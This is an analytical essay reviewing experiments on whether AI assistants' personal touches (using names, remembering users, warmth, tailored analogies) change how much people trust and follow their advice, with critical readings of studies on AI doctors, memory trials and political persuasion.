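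Heyselaar's explanation is that the novelty wore off. In the early 1990s hardly anyone had met a computer that behaved socially, but by 2022 desktop computers were commonplace. The replication doesn't show this directly, because it can't distinguish an effect that faded from one that was always small or absent. Very small experiments fairly often produce large differences by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish those than null results. Chiasson (2004) had already found little evidence of such effects in children, who responded positively to the computer whether or not it praised them or shared a team with them. This doesn't fit well with Reeves and Nass's claim that the reactions occur in every group, although the children were so positive in every condition that there was little room for an effect to appear.

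Heyselaar also acknowledges that participants in 2022 may have assumed that the two computers were connected, and so been polite to both.

This leaves open whether personal touches work on chatbot users, because the 1994 procedure deliberately left them out. The computer never used the participant's name, never called itself "I" (it said "this computer") and never expressed emotions. A modern assistant can do all three. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots because they are new and give richer social signals than a desktop computer.

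If novelty, the first of those reasons, drives the effect, then the effect should fade as people get used to chatbots, as Heyselaar expects. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, which similarly predicts that people who spend a lot of time with machines gradually stop applying the habits they learned with other people and develop habits specific to machines. For instance, an experienced user might learn that an assistant says "Great question!" about every question.

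### Warmth and competence

Even if people judge an assistant much as they would a person, friendliness may not make it a more convincing adviser. According to the stereotype content model, people judge others on warmth (roughly, whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can do what they intend). Yazan and colleagues cite research in which both predicted trust in AI, with warmth the stronger predictor. They also cite work in which users who saw a chatbot as personalized tended to see it as warm and competent. Much of this evidence consists of correlations between ratings, and people who like a chatbot will probably rate it highly on everything.

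Which dimension matters more should depend on what the user is worried about. Signs of good will might reassure Maria if she suspects that the assistant is steering her towards a particular bank's credit card, but they shouldn't if she doubts that it can do the sums. The two dimensions can also move in opposite directions. Miura and Nittono cite a 1983 study by Teresa Amabile in which people judged harsh reviewers more intelligent than those who gave praise. In their own second experiment, students rated the flattering computer's performance lowest, at 3.4 out of 10, against 3.8 for the critical computer and 4.3 for the one that gave no messages. The differences weren't significant, but they are the opposite of what Fogg and Nass found.

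### Why a personal touch might backfire

People who notice an attempt to persuade them can discount it. They have an obvious reason to discount flattery, since flatterers usually want something. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a paper on AI sycophancy, treats this as one of sycophancy's two defining features, along with slavishness.

It is less clear how well people protect themselves from flattery. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, even obviously manipulative compliments are remarkably effective. But Miura and Nittono cite Cialdini's view that flattery stops working once people see that it is meant to make them like the flatterer. These claims may be compatible with the results of Fogg and Nass, whose participants knew the praise was empty but had no reason to think it was meant to get something from them. A user who thinks a chatbot's warmth exists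 to sell subscriptions does have such a reason.

People who feel pressured by a message may reject it, or even do the opposite of what it recommends, to protect their freedom to choose. This response is called reactance. In 2008 a team led by the marketing researcher Tiffany White surveyed undergraduates about marketing emails whose personal data ranged from a name and hometown to more detailed information. Highly personalized emails could have what White called a "boomerang effect" if they offered little value and didn't explain why the personal details mattered, the Illinois News Bureau reported. By that standard, the puppy is a poor detail to include in Maria's answer, because it has nothing to do with her credit card. The date when her interest-free period ends is at least as private, but it is clearly relevant to the advice.

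A third reason is discomfort about privacy, because a message that uses someone's name also reminds them that the sender has data about them. Wattal and colleagues (2012), in *What's in a “Name”?*, analysed over 10 million advertising emails that a website had sent to more than 600,000 customers. Customers responded well when the emails featured products that matched their preferences without mentioning the use of their data, but badly when the emails greeted them by name. The reaction to greetings was worse among customers who didn't know the company well, according to Temple University's *Professor Sunil Wattal measures the business value of personalization* (2012). These reactions resemble the complaints about ChatGPT in 2025, several of which came from people who had never told it their names.

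Wattal and colleagues seem to contradict Sahni and colleagues on the effect of names. Sahni and colleagues' randomized experiments are the better guide to what a name causes, because Wattal and colleagues had to use a statistical model to allow for differences between customers. But Sahni and colleagues tested names in subject lines, where a name helps people pick an email out of a crowded inbox, which a greeting doesn't do. Wattal and colleagues tested greetings, which are closer to "Hi Maria" at the top of an assistant's answer, so their negative result shouldn't be dismissed.

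Personal touches can also interfere with each other. *Digital presence in service recovery* (Walsh, 2022) studied emails that apologised to customers for poor service. Emails that both greeted customers by first name and included an employee's photograph could lower their satisfaction, apparently because the combination weakened their sense of rapport. Compensation reduced this effect. Adding a name, a memory and emojis to the same answer may therefore be less effective than adding any one of them alone.

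### Rival predictions for AI advice

The table shows what each mechanism would do to users' decisions if it acted alone.

| Mechanism | Right advice | Wrong advice | Strongest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: the assistant seems likeable, so the answer seems sound | Followed more | Followed more | The user is tired, hurried or unable to check |
| Closer reading | Followed more | Followed less, if the error is visible | The user knows something about the subject |
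| Apparent tailoring | Followed more | Followed more | The user expects tailored advice to be better |
| Politeness or gratitude towards the machine | Rated higher, followed equally | Rated higher, followed equally | The technology is new to the user |
| Suspicion, reactance or privacy discomfort | Followed less | Followed less | The detail is irrelevant, or the user never supplied it |

Closer reading is the only mechanism in the table that would reliably help users tell good advice from bad. But it works only when they can see the error, and chatbots' errors are often plausible. If Maria reads a fluent but mistaken explanation of compound interest twice, she may end up more convinced by it. To distinguish closer reading from a shortcut, experimenters would have to include some wrong answers that a careful reader could catch and some that only an expert could.

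The table has no row for warmth because warmth's predicted effect depends on what the user doubts. It should increase reliance among people who question the assistant's motives, but have no effect, or even do some harm, among those who question its ability.

A personal touch may also work through different mechanisms in different people. Suppose half of users like being addressed by name and follow the advice 10 percentage points more often, while the other half find it creepy and follow it 10 points less often. The average effect is zero, even though the name changed the behaviour of both groups. An experimenter would miss this unless they also compared users by something that separates the groups, such as whether they had given the assistant their name.

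The effects of these mechanisms should also change differently over time. The effects of novelty and politeness should fade, as should the effect of any compliment that users come to recognise as automatic. Liking could instead grow over months of friendly conversations, especially if the assistant remembers earlier ones. After a year, users might therefore respond to an assistant's personal touches more or less than they did in the first week, and a twenty-minute experiment can't show which.

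## Do people follow AI advice more when the assistant uses their name or remembers them?

In questionnaires, people who feel that an assistant adapts to them also tend to trust it more. Sherrie Komiak and Izak Benbasat reported this link in 2006 for programs that recommend products. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link among 1,343 people in seven Western countries who had used chatbots for emotional support. With ratings for privacy, bias and humanlike manner held equal, people who rated personalization one standard deviation higher had, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation more trust. The link between privacy ratings and trust was almost twice as large. The link between personalization and trust was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and too weak to distinguish from chance in Britain and the United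 States.

We can't tell from these figures whether personalization causes trust. Trust may come first, since Maria is more likely to tell an assistant about her debts if she already trusts it, and the more she tells it, the better it can fit its answers to her. People who like their chatbot may also give it good marks for everything. In this survey, ratings of all the qualities were closely related to one another, with estimated correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. And some chatbots may have earned high ratings for both personalization and trust by giving better advice.

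People can feel that a chatbot remembers them when it doesn't. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave about half of their participants a chatbot that stored nothing from earlier conversations. Within this group, people with a friendlier version rated it 13 points more personalized on a 100-point scale. They were reacting to the chatbot's manner, but researchers using a survey would count their answers as evidence about personalization.

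The trust people report in a questionnaire may also have little to do with their behaviour. Among respondents without a college degree in Amat-Lefort and colleagues' study, trust didn't detectably predict how often they used chatbots for support, but the benefits they saw in chatbots predicted it strongly. Frequent use also doesn't mean that someone follows a chatbot's advice.

### AI doctors that remember their patients

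To measure how being remembered affects people, experimenters have to choose at random whom the assistant remembers. Researchers at Penn State and elsewhere did this in two experiments with scripted online doctors.

*Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 212 people consulted a doctor about Covid-19 in two online chats about ten days apart. The doctor was always a chatbot, but the researchers introduced it to some participants as a human, to others as an AI and to the rest as an AI-assisted human. On the second visit, the doctor greeted some patients by name ("Welcome, Lisa"), recalled whether they had heart disease and mentioned what they had said about washing their hands. It asked the others for their names and medical details again. The researchers modelled its recommendations on an official American symptom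 checker. Afterwards, patients rated statements such as "I intend to follow this doctor's health suggestions".

Patients found an AI doctor more intrusive and were less inclined to follow its advice when it used their names and medical history, according to Penn State's *Patients may not take advice from AI doctors who know their names*. But they were less inclined to follow a human doctor's advice if he had forgotten them. Since the recommendations were sensible, the personal touches would have made patients rely too little on the AI doctor. These patients had typed in their names themselves, unlike several of the ChatGPT users who complained in 2025. If the effect is real, people can dislike a machine using their name even when they know where it got the name.

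But the evidence for the effect is weak. It rests on an interaction, meaning that the effect of remembering patients differed between the doctors, and this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .09). An interaction also doesn't show by itself that remembering lowered compliance with the AI doctor. In addition, 54 of the 69 patients with the "human" doctor believed afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The 69 patients as a group still complied more when he remembered them, which is odd if people dislike being remembered by a machine.

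Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, grouping people by which doctor they thought they had met. The interaction was then clearer (p = .036), but the groups were no longer random. Someone might have concluded that the doctor was human because they found his advice convincing.

*When an AI Doctor Gets Personal* (2024) separated medical details from social ones, such as a patient's job and hobbies. According to Penn State's *Personal info and privacy control may be key to better visits*, 382 people talked to a scripted doctor about topics like diet, sleep and mental health, and returned about two weeks later. The doctor then either recalled something about them or asked them to repeat it, and gave much the same advice as before. At the end, half of them could choose whether to save the visit and their information on the platform.

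Patients were more satisfied with an AI doctor that recalled social details about them, but only when they were given the choice. They felt close to the human doctor even when he recalled nothing. The AI doctor's patients apparently took its recall as a sign of effort, though it had made none. This surprised Cheng Chen, the lead author, because AI systems treat all data the same.

Chen suggested that recalling social details might also lead patients to comply more, but Penn State reports only how satisfied they were, not whether they relied on the advice. The satisfaction result also depends on a particular combination of doctor, recall and privacy choice. The study had three kinds of doctor, at least two kinds of second visit and two privacy conditions, so each combination averaged at most about 32 people, few enough that the result needs repeating.

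### Five days of relationship advice

The doctors followed scripts, whereas Maria's assistant writes a new answer to whatever she asks. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial much closer to her situation. Google has a commercial interest in the results, since its Gemini assistant also learns from past chats, but the researchers registered their main outcomes in advance.

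All 992 participants first filled in a long questionnaire about such things as their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. On each of the next five days, they spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing relationships with a chatbot. One day they talked about setting boundaries, and on another they planned a difficult conversation with someone in their life. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of three arms:

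- no personalization, where the chatbot started afresh every day;
- memory, where it received a summary of the earlier conversations;
- survey, where it received a summary of the person's questionnaire.

The trial mainly tested content personalization and the general impression of being known, not names or cheerful reminders. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use personal details subtly, for instance by recommending the library as a quiet place to study without mentioning that the user likes quiet places. It also had to introduce each day's topic neutrally, without referring to the user's history. Under these instructions, it could have advised Maria to clear her card just before June, but it wouldn't have opened by mentioning her puppy.

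Participants noticed the personalization anyway. On a seven-point scale, they rated the memory chatbot 0.80 points more personalized than the plain one (0.67 standard deviations), and the survey chatbot 0.94 points more (0.79 standard deviations). But they didn't like the personalized chatbots more, feel closer to them, or find them more competent, useful or creepy.

Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose from day to day in all three arms. Competence ratings rose by about 0.15 standard deviations per session, or 0.6 by the fifth day. The plain chatbot had no more information about its users on the fifth day than on the first, so memory can't explain why its ratings rose. Users may have been discovering how good it was, or getting used to it. The topic also changed every day, and people may find a chatbot more useful for planning a conversation than for reflecting on their values.

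#### Willingness to act on the advice

After every session, participants rated the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today". The table compares the personalized arms with the plain one on this rating and on a task at the end of the trial. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals based on the standard errors in the paper.

| | Memory compared with plain | Survey compared with plain |
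|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act on the advice, first day (1 to 7) | −0.34 (−0.56 to −0.12) | −0.39 (−0.63 to −0.15) |
| Impossible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | +0.12 (−0.27 to 0.51) | +0.17 (−0.22 to 0.56) |
| Plausible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | +0.48 (0.06 to 0.90) | +0.28 (−0.15 to 0.71) |

On the first day, participants in both personalized arms were less willing to act on the advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may be reactance, because a chatbot can seem presumptuous if it appears to know you before you are acquainted. That might explain the result in the survey arm, but the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that day.

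The personalized chatbots also had different instructions from the plain one, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this may explain the difference. I think the instructions are the more likely cause, because the drop was almost as large without personal information as with it. For example, the personalized chatbots were told that they knew "so much about the user" that very few of their responses should be generic, which wasn't true of the memory chatbot until the second day. Unlike the plain chatbot, they were also told to match the user's tone and emotional intensity.

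This complicates every comparison with the plain arm, because the instructions may have hidden a benefit of the memories. The change in willingness over the five days isolates memory better, because the memory chatbot's instructions stayed the same while its summaries grew. If being remembered makes people more receptive, their willingness to act should have risen faster than in the plain arm. It rose faster by only 0.02 points per session (p = .45), or less than a tenth of a point over the trial, and the standard error makes an extra rise of more than about 0.3 points unlikely.

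This comparison is also imperfect, because people may gradually get used to a chatbot's style. In the survey arm, willingness rose 0.05 points per session faster than in the plain arm (p = .046), even though the chatbot's summary of the questionnaire never changed. These estimates imply that on the fifth day, participants in both personalized arms were still slightly less willing to act on the advice than those in the plain arm.

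These ratings also measure only what people said they would do. If personalization did make them more cautious, we can't tell whether the caution was wise.

#### The paperclip task

To measure overreliance, Akbulut and colleagues needed suggestions that were clearly right or wrong. After the last conversation, they asked participants to list up to 20 workable uses for a paperclip. They promised 10 cents for each use and another $2 if all of them were workable, but they eventually paid everyone the full amount. Participants who got stuck could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers counted how many of the impossible suggestions each participant listed.

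Participants in the personalized arms didn't accept detectably more of the impossible suggestions, and an average increase of much more than half a suggestion out of ten is unlikely, based on the table. Those in the memory arm accepted about half a suggestion more when the suggestions were plausible (d = 0.17, p = .027). Taken at face value, this is good news, since memory would have reduced underreliance without increasing overreliance.

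But the result for plausible suggestions comes from an exploratory analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons. The trial had about 16 outcomes and two personalized arms, so we would expect one or two results this strong by chance. The researchers also didn't test whether memory affected plausible suggestions more than impossible ones, which a claim about better calibration would require.

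The task can show whether five days of personalized conversation make people careless about an assistant's suggestions in general. But everyone saw the same suggestions, and none was personalized, so it can't show whether a personal touch makes a particular piece of advice more convincing. The task also covered a different subject from the conversations. Trust can be specific to one function, according to Lee and See, so people who had come to trust a chatbot about forgiveness may not have trusted it about paperclips.

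The errors were also easier to spot than many chatbot mistakes, since anyone who thinks about slicing bread with a paperclip will see the problem. The task is therefore a better test of inattention than of misplaced faith in an expert.

Some of the "impossible" uses are arguably possible. One was to replace a compass needle, which a magnetized steel paperclip can do. Another was to pick a deadbolt lock, and many people will have seen someone pick a lock with a paperclip in a film. The researchers used a language model to match participants' answers to the suggestions by meaning, so someone who thought of the lock without opening the window would still have counted as accepting bad advice. These flaws should affect all three arms about equally, so they are unlikely to create a false difference, but they could hide a small real one. The trial also had only about 330 people per arm, fewer than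 the 380 the researchers wanted in order to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

#### Confiding in the chatbot and asking other people

The number of feelings, opinions, experiences and facts about themselves that participants disclosed rose faster in the memory arm than in the plain arm (p = .011), but participants in the memory arm didn't rate their conversations as deeper or more intimate. This result was also exploratory. If it holds up, it could matter over months, because the more people disclose, the more an assistant can bring up later.

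Other results were evidence against greater dependence on AI. At the end of the trial, participants in both personalized arms agreed slightly less strongly than those in the plain arm that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues also report that people in the plain and memory arms became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those in the survey arm did not. They speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

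### A month with a chatbot that remembers

Five days may be too short for memory to make much difference. Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, studied 1,996 British adults over four weeks in 2025. Every weekday, participants talked for five to ten minutes with a version of Meta's language model Llama about either personal matters or British politics. For a random half of them, another model summarised the earlier conversations, and the chatbot had instructions to use them.

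Participants clearly noticed the memory. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember their previous conversations, those whose chatbot had memory answered 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 33 for those whose chatbot didn't. But memory made no detectable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or to their emotional and social health. If people liked an assistant more for remembering them, these daily ratings should have shown it.

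Memory did slightly change how people thought about the chatbot. It moved them about 3 points out of 100 towards seeing it as a friend instead of a tool, and they rated AI assistants in general 4.5 points more conscious. Yan and colleagues saw a similar effect in some of their simulated users. But the people in this trial didn't find the chatbot any more helpful, so people can apparently anthropomorphize a chatbot a little more without thinking its advice is better.

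#### The chatbot's manner

The chatbot's manner mattered more than its memory. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. On average, people rated them 5 points more likeable and 7 points more engaging than the cold versions, but no more helpful. People found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing, and the most extreme version put them off.

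The relationship-seeking versions also raised a weekly measure of reliance by 2.7 points, and talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points. Kirk and colleagues describe the effects of memory as mostly null and don't single out a similar rise in reliance from it.

Their measure of reliance combines two statements, neither of which distinguishes good advice from bad. One is that the participant used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice that week, which is close to reliance as Lee and See define it. The other is that the participant wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, which sounds more like attachment.

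In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones on engagingness, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, as people tired of the friendlier versions and warmed to the colder ones. But participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased over the month, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People can therefore become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less.

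The trial also included more direct tests of influence. Each week, participants talked with the chatbot about a moral dilemma and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues left these results for a separate paper. The results could be more informative than the ratings, because donating costs participants money.

### How many people follow the advice anyway

The effects are small, perhaps partly because most people already follow a chatbot's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite up to 79% from the same research and add that people followed the advice even on high-stakes decisions that are hard to reverse.

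If three quarters of people follow the advice without a personal touch, adding one can raise that share by at most 25 percentage points. The real limit is probably lower, because some people will have good reasons to ignore the advice or no opportunity to act on it. An experimenter testing whether personal touches increase reliance would do better to choose advice that only about half of people follow without them.

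Much of the advice may have been sound, but participants who followed it had no measurable gain in well-being two or three weeks later. If advice like this does little good on average, a personal touch that got more people to follow it wouldn't help them much either.

However, whether people follow AI advice depends partly on its content. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. Both answers Maria receives give the same good reason for paying off the credit card. If she goes mainly by the reason, the mention of her puppy should make little difference to what she does with her £200.

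## Does advice framed around the user's own background persuade more?

Comparing Maria's credit card to a bleed because she is a nurse is an example of contextualization. Yazan and colleagues tested contextualization and warmth in their experiment on the fictional flood barrier. The assistant that used neither was the most persuasive.

### Four versions of the same argument

The 407 participants, all in the United Kingdom, first gave their line of work or study and their hobbies. They then read that floods were getting worse in a city called Harborview, which might install a barrier called StormShield. Experts had identified what could go wrong and recommended a budget to cover the risks, but this budget would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve it and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

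Next, the participants questioned an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers had given it a fixed set of arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Each answer had a one-sentence reply, three bullet points and a closing sentence that encouraged the participant to reconsider the budget.

The contextualized assistant added "Let me explain it based on your background in [the person's field or hobby]" and used analogies and terms from that area. The warm assistant opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. About 100 people talked to each of the four versions, then decided again and updated their confidence.

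| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points out of 100) | Participants who first approved the budget and then rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Contextualized | 4.4 | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm | 4.0 | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm and contextualized | 8.2 | 44 of 78 (56%) |

Confidence in the experts started at about 67 in every group. The plain assistant lowered it the most, and adding either cue alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. The assistant with both cues lowered confidence by about 8 points. If the two losses had added up, it would have raised confidence slightly. The difference of roughly 11 points is the interaction between the cues.

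After adjustment for differences between participants, the assistant with both cues was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.2 points less to 3.0 points more. A company that added both cues to make its assistant more convincing could therefore expect a gain of three points at best, and quite possibly a loss.

The apparent harm from each cue alone is less certain. The p-values were about .03 for each cue and .017 for the interaction. The researchers calculated that their sample could reliably detect somewhat bigger effects, but not effects of the size they found. In a study like this, an effect tends to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated it, so the true losses are probably smaller than 7 points. Averaged over both tones, contextualization made a difference of only −1.7 points (−6.4 to 2.9).

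### Why would an analogy make an argument weaker?

One possible explanation is dilution, people's tendency to give less weight to relevant information when it is mixed with irrelevant information. Contextualized answers were about 21 words longer than the others, but the extra words added no information about the budget. Similarly, someone who asks about flood risk and gets a comparison with their pottery hobby may forget the argument because they remember the comparison instead.

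Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, observed something similar with film recommendations. References to films a user had already seen could make an explanation more appealing, but too much detail made it feel redundant. The benefit also depended on whether the explanation suited the user's taste in genres and stories.

Dilution can't explain the whole pattern, because contextualization added just as many words to the warm assistant's answers without making them less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may fit a chatty assistant but seem out of place in a formal one. They also suggest that emojis made the warm assistant seem less competent, or that praise and tailoring revealed an intention to persuade. They didn't ask participants whether the answers seemed unnatural or manipulative, so these explanations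 are guesses.

The cues also made the answers easier to read. On a standard readability scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the plain answers scored 26 and those with both cues scored 44. When the researchers controlled for readability, neither cue had a significant effect by itself. When they controlled only for length, warmth still had a significant effect but contextualization did not. The interaction between the two cues remained significant in every analysis.

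This doesn't mean that length or readability caused the losses. Neither one significantly predicted how far people's confidence fell, and it would be odd for an argument to be less convincing because it was easier to read. The analogies themselves made the answers longer and simpler, so adjusting for length and readability may also remove part of the analogies' effect. A cleaner experiment would give the plain assistant an equally long and simple analogy from someone else's background. If a nurse then found the medical analogy no more persuasive than one about accounting, its connection with her own life wouldn't matter.

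The warm and neutral assistants also differed less than their labels suggest. Participants rated the neutral assistants 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, already above the midpoint, and the warm ones 5.4. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding praise and emojis to a fairly friendly assistant, but not the effect of making a cold assistant friendly.

That may be one reason why neither cue detectably changed trust. The researchers measured emotional trust with statements about, for example, feeling comfortable relying on the assistant, and competent trust with statements about its honesty and lack of bias. Across all four groups, emotional trust averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 7, and competent trust between 4.8 and 5.1. The plain assistant scored slightly higher than the others on both. Participants who reported more competent trust shifted further from the experts, while those who reported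 more emotional trust shifted less. But they rated their trust after making their decisions, so being persuaded may have raised their trust rather than the reverse.

### Confidence moved, but decisions didn't

Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they got. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

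The similar percentages don't rule out moderate effects. When the table's counts are pooled over both tones, the estimated effect of contextualization on the share who switched is about −4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −15 to +8. The estimated effect of warmth is almost exactly zero, with a margin of about 11 points either way.

After the conversation, participants still rated their confidence in the experts at 60 out of 100 on average, yet two thirds of them rejected the budget. This might also be because they were asked whether they would approve it "as is". Someone could respect the experts and still prefer a smaller budget that left more for schools.

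Yazan and colleagues conclude that people readily defer to an AI over experts, even without personalization. The study's design makes this hard to establish. The assistant spoke last and ended every answer by encouraging participants to reconsider. No group heard the same arguments from a person, or made the decision twice without hearing any. Some participants may have found the arguments good, and others may have changed their answer because they thought they were expected to. The budget was also imaginary, so changing their minds had no real consequences for them.

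These problems affect all four versions equally, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the budget question has no correct answer, so the comparison can't show misplaced trust. The group's question-answering experiment on warmth is better suited to that.

### People who know the jargon

Participants also rated how familiar they were with seven terms, including "hallucination", "token" and "prompt". Those who claimed more familiarity had less trust in the assistant's competence. They were still more likely to reject the budget in the end, even after the researchers controlled for trust and the first decision.

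Yazan and colleagues offer two explanations. People who know about AI may overrate their ability to judge its advice, or they may use an argument they find helpful without thinking highly of its source. The second would be sensible. Maria can distrust an assistant and still accept its point about a 22% interest rate, because she can check the rate on her statement.

The study measured reliance by votes against the budget, which may also explain the result. People who are familiar with technical terms might be harder to convince that an automated flood barrier needs so much money set aside for risks, whoever raises the doubt. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that the familiarity ratings may also reflect confidence more than knowledge, and they cite research using objective tests in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. The result therefore doesn't show that learning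 about AI makes people rely on it more, but it is a good reason not to assume that people who report low trust in a questionnaire are protected from being influenced.

### Debates and advertisements

Earlier research seemed to show that tailoring makes AI much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate topics such as school uniforms with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing.

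GPT-4 with the six facts had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of bringing participants closer to its side. Without them, its odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so to find out what the personal facts added, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without them.

The original paper reported that this difference was significant (p = .04). In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* reported a calculation error and a new p-value of .07. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the confidence interval runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The result is inconclusive and doesn't show that tailoring failed. With only 150 debates of each kind, the experiment was too small to measure the effect of the facts precisely.

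The participants may not have noticed the tailoring either. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at a time and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. The style of its arguments was much the same with and without facts about its opponent. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues instead. If so, they tested a change of content, not the effect of telling someone that an explanation is based on their background.

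*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages tailored to personality and moral values. Most of the experiments compared messages written for different kinds of people. For example, people who were more extraverted preferred an iPhone ad written for extraverts to one written for introverts. The matching ad may have attracted them, or the other one may have put them off. Telling people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities didn't detectably weaken the preference.

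Their last experiment compared generic ads with ads that ChatGPT tailored to each reader's most distinctive personality trait. The 297 participants saw ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers. People who first saw a tailored Rome ad were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw a generic one (p = .037). For sneakers, the tailored ads had no significant advantage.

The Rome result is the best evidence here that a tailored message can work better than a generic one, but part of the advantage may come from better writing. In the examples that Matz and colleagues print, all three tailored Rome ads are longer than the generic one. A fairer comparison would use an equally detailed ad written for somebody else. Another of their experiments came close to this by showing each of 320 people one iPhone ad and one political speech, each of which might or might not match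 their profile. People rated matching messages as more effective, but showed no detectable increase in willingness to spend or donate.

The Rome ads also changed what readers learned about the trip. An ad for sociable people described bars and nightlife, while one for disorganized people promised a weekend without schedules. This is closer to content personalization than to contextualization, so paying more for the trip isn't necessarily a mistake.

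### Tests against an untailored AI

Much larger experiments have found that tailoring adds little once the comparison is with an equally capable AI that doesn't tailor. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with 19 language models on 707 political issues. The researchers tried three kinds of personalization:

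- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on conversations that included such information along with age, gender, party and other details.
- They used a second model, which had the same personal information, to pick the most promising of 12 or 20 possible replies.

Together, these methods increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. A typical conversation shifted opinions by about 9 points, so personalization accounted for very little of the persuasion.

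Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points of persuasion compared with telling it only to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personalization had roughly the same effect as one or two extra claims. The models' claims also tended to be less accurate when they made more of them. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. A long list of confident facts therefore seems to be a bigger source of unearned trust than a reference to the user's job.

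*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) shows why the comparison group matters. In the first three experiments, on elections in the United States and Canada and a ballot measure in Massachusetts, the chatbots tailored their answers to participants' political preferences. A post hoc analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. But perhaps the chatbots personalized more when people told them more, and those people may have been easier to persuade anyway.

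The fourth experiment, with 2,118 people before the 2025 Polish presidential election, randomly assigned some of them to a chatbot that didn't personalize. The lack of personalization made no detectable difference to which candidate people said they would vote for. Taking away facts and evidence mattered much more. The usual chatbot arguing for Karol Nawrocki raised preference for him by 5.2 points out of 100, but one that avoided facts raised it by only 0.4.

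Two other results from Poland are more favourable to personalization. The chatbot for Nawrocki's rival, Rafał Trzaskowski, made Trzaskowski's supporters more likely to say they would vote, but this effect was 5.2 points weaker without personalization (p = .016). People who talked to that chatbot also reported about 3 points less trust in AI, out of 100, when it didn't personalize (p = .061). The first result did not appear among Nawrocki's supporters, and the second may be due to chance. Still, Lin and colleagues' data are consistent with a small effect on trust even where personalization doesn't change people's choice of candidate.

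Two further studies had similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's targeted political messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than its untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear advantage for customized messages over a generic one.

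### What the assistant tailors

These studies conflict partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Showing that a tailored message persuades more than a human debater or a mismatched ad doesn't show that it persuades more than a good generic message.

Even an untailored chatbot adapts to what the user says. If Maria objects that she needs savings in case the boiler breaks, any competent assistant will address that concern, whether or not it has stored information about her. That information can help only with things she hasn't mentioned. This may be why personalization adds so little in conversations but sometimes helps in ads, which can't respond to the reader.

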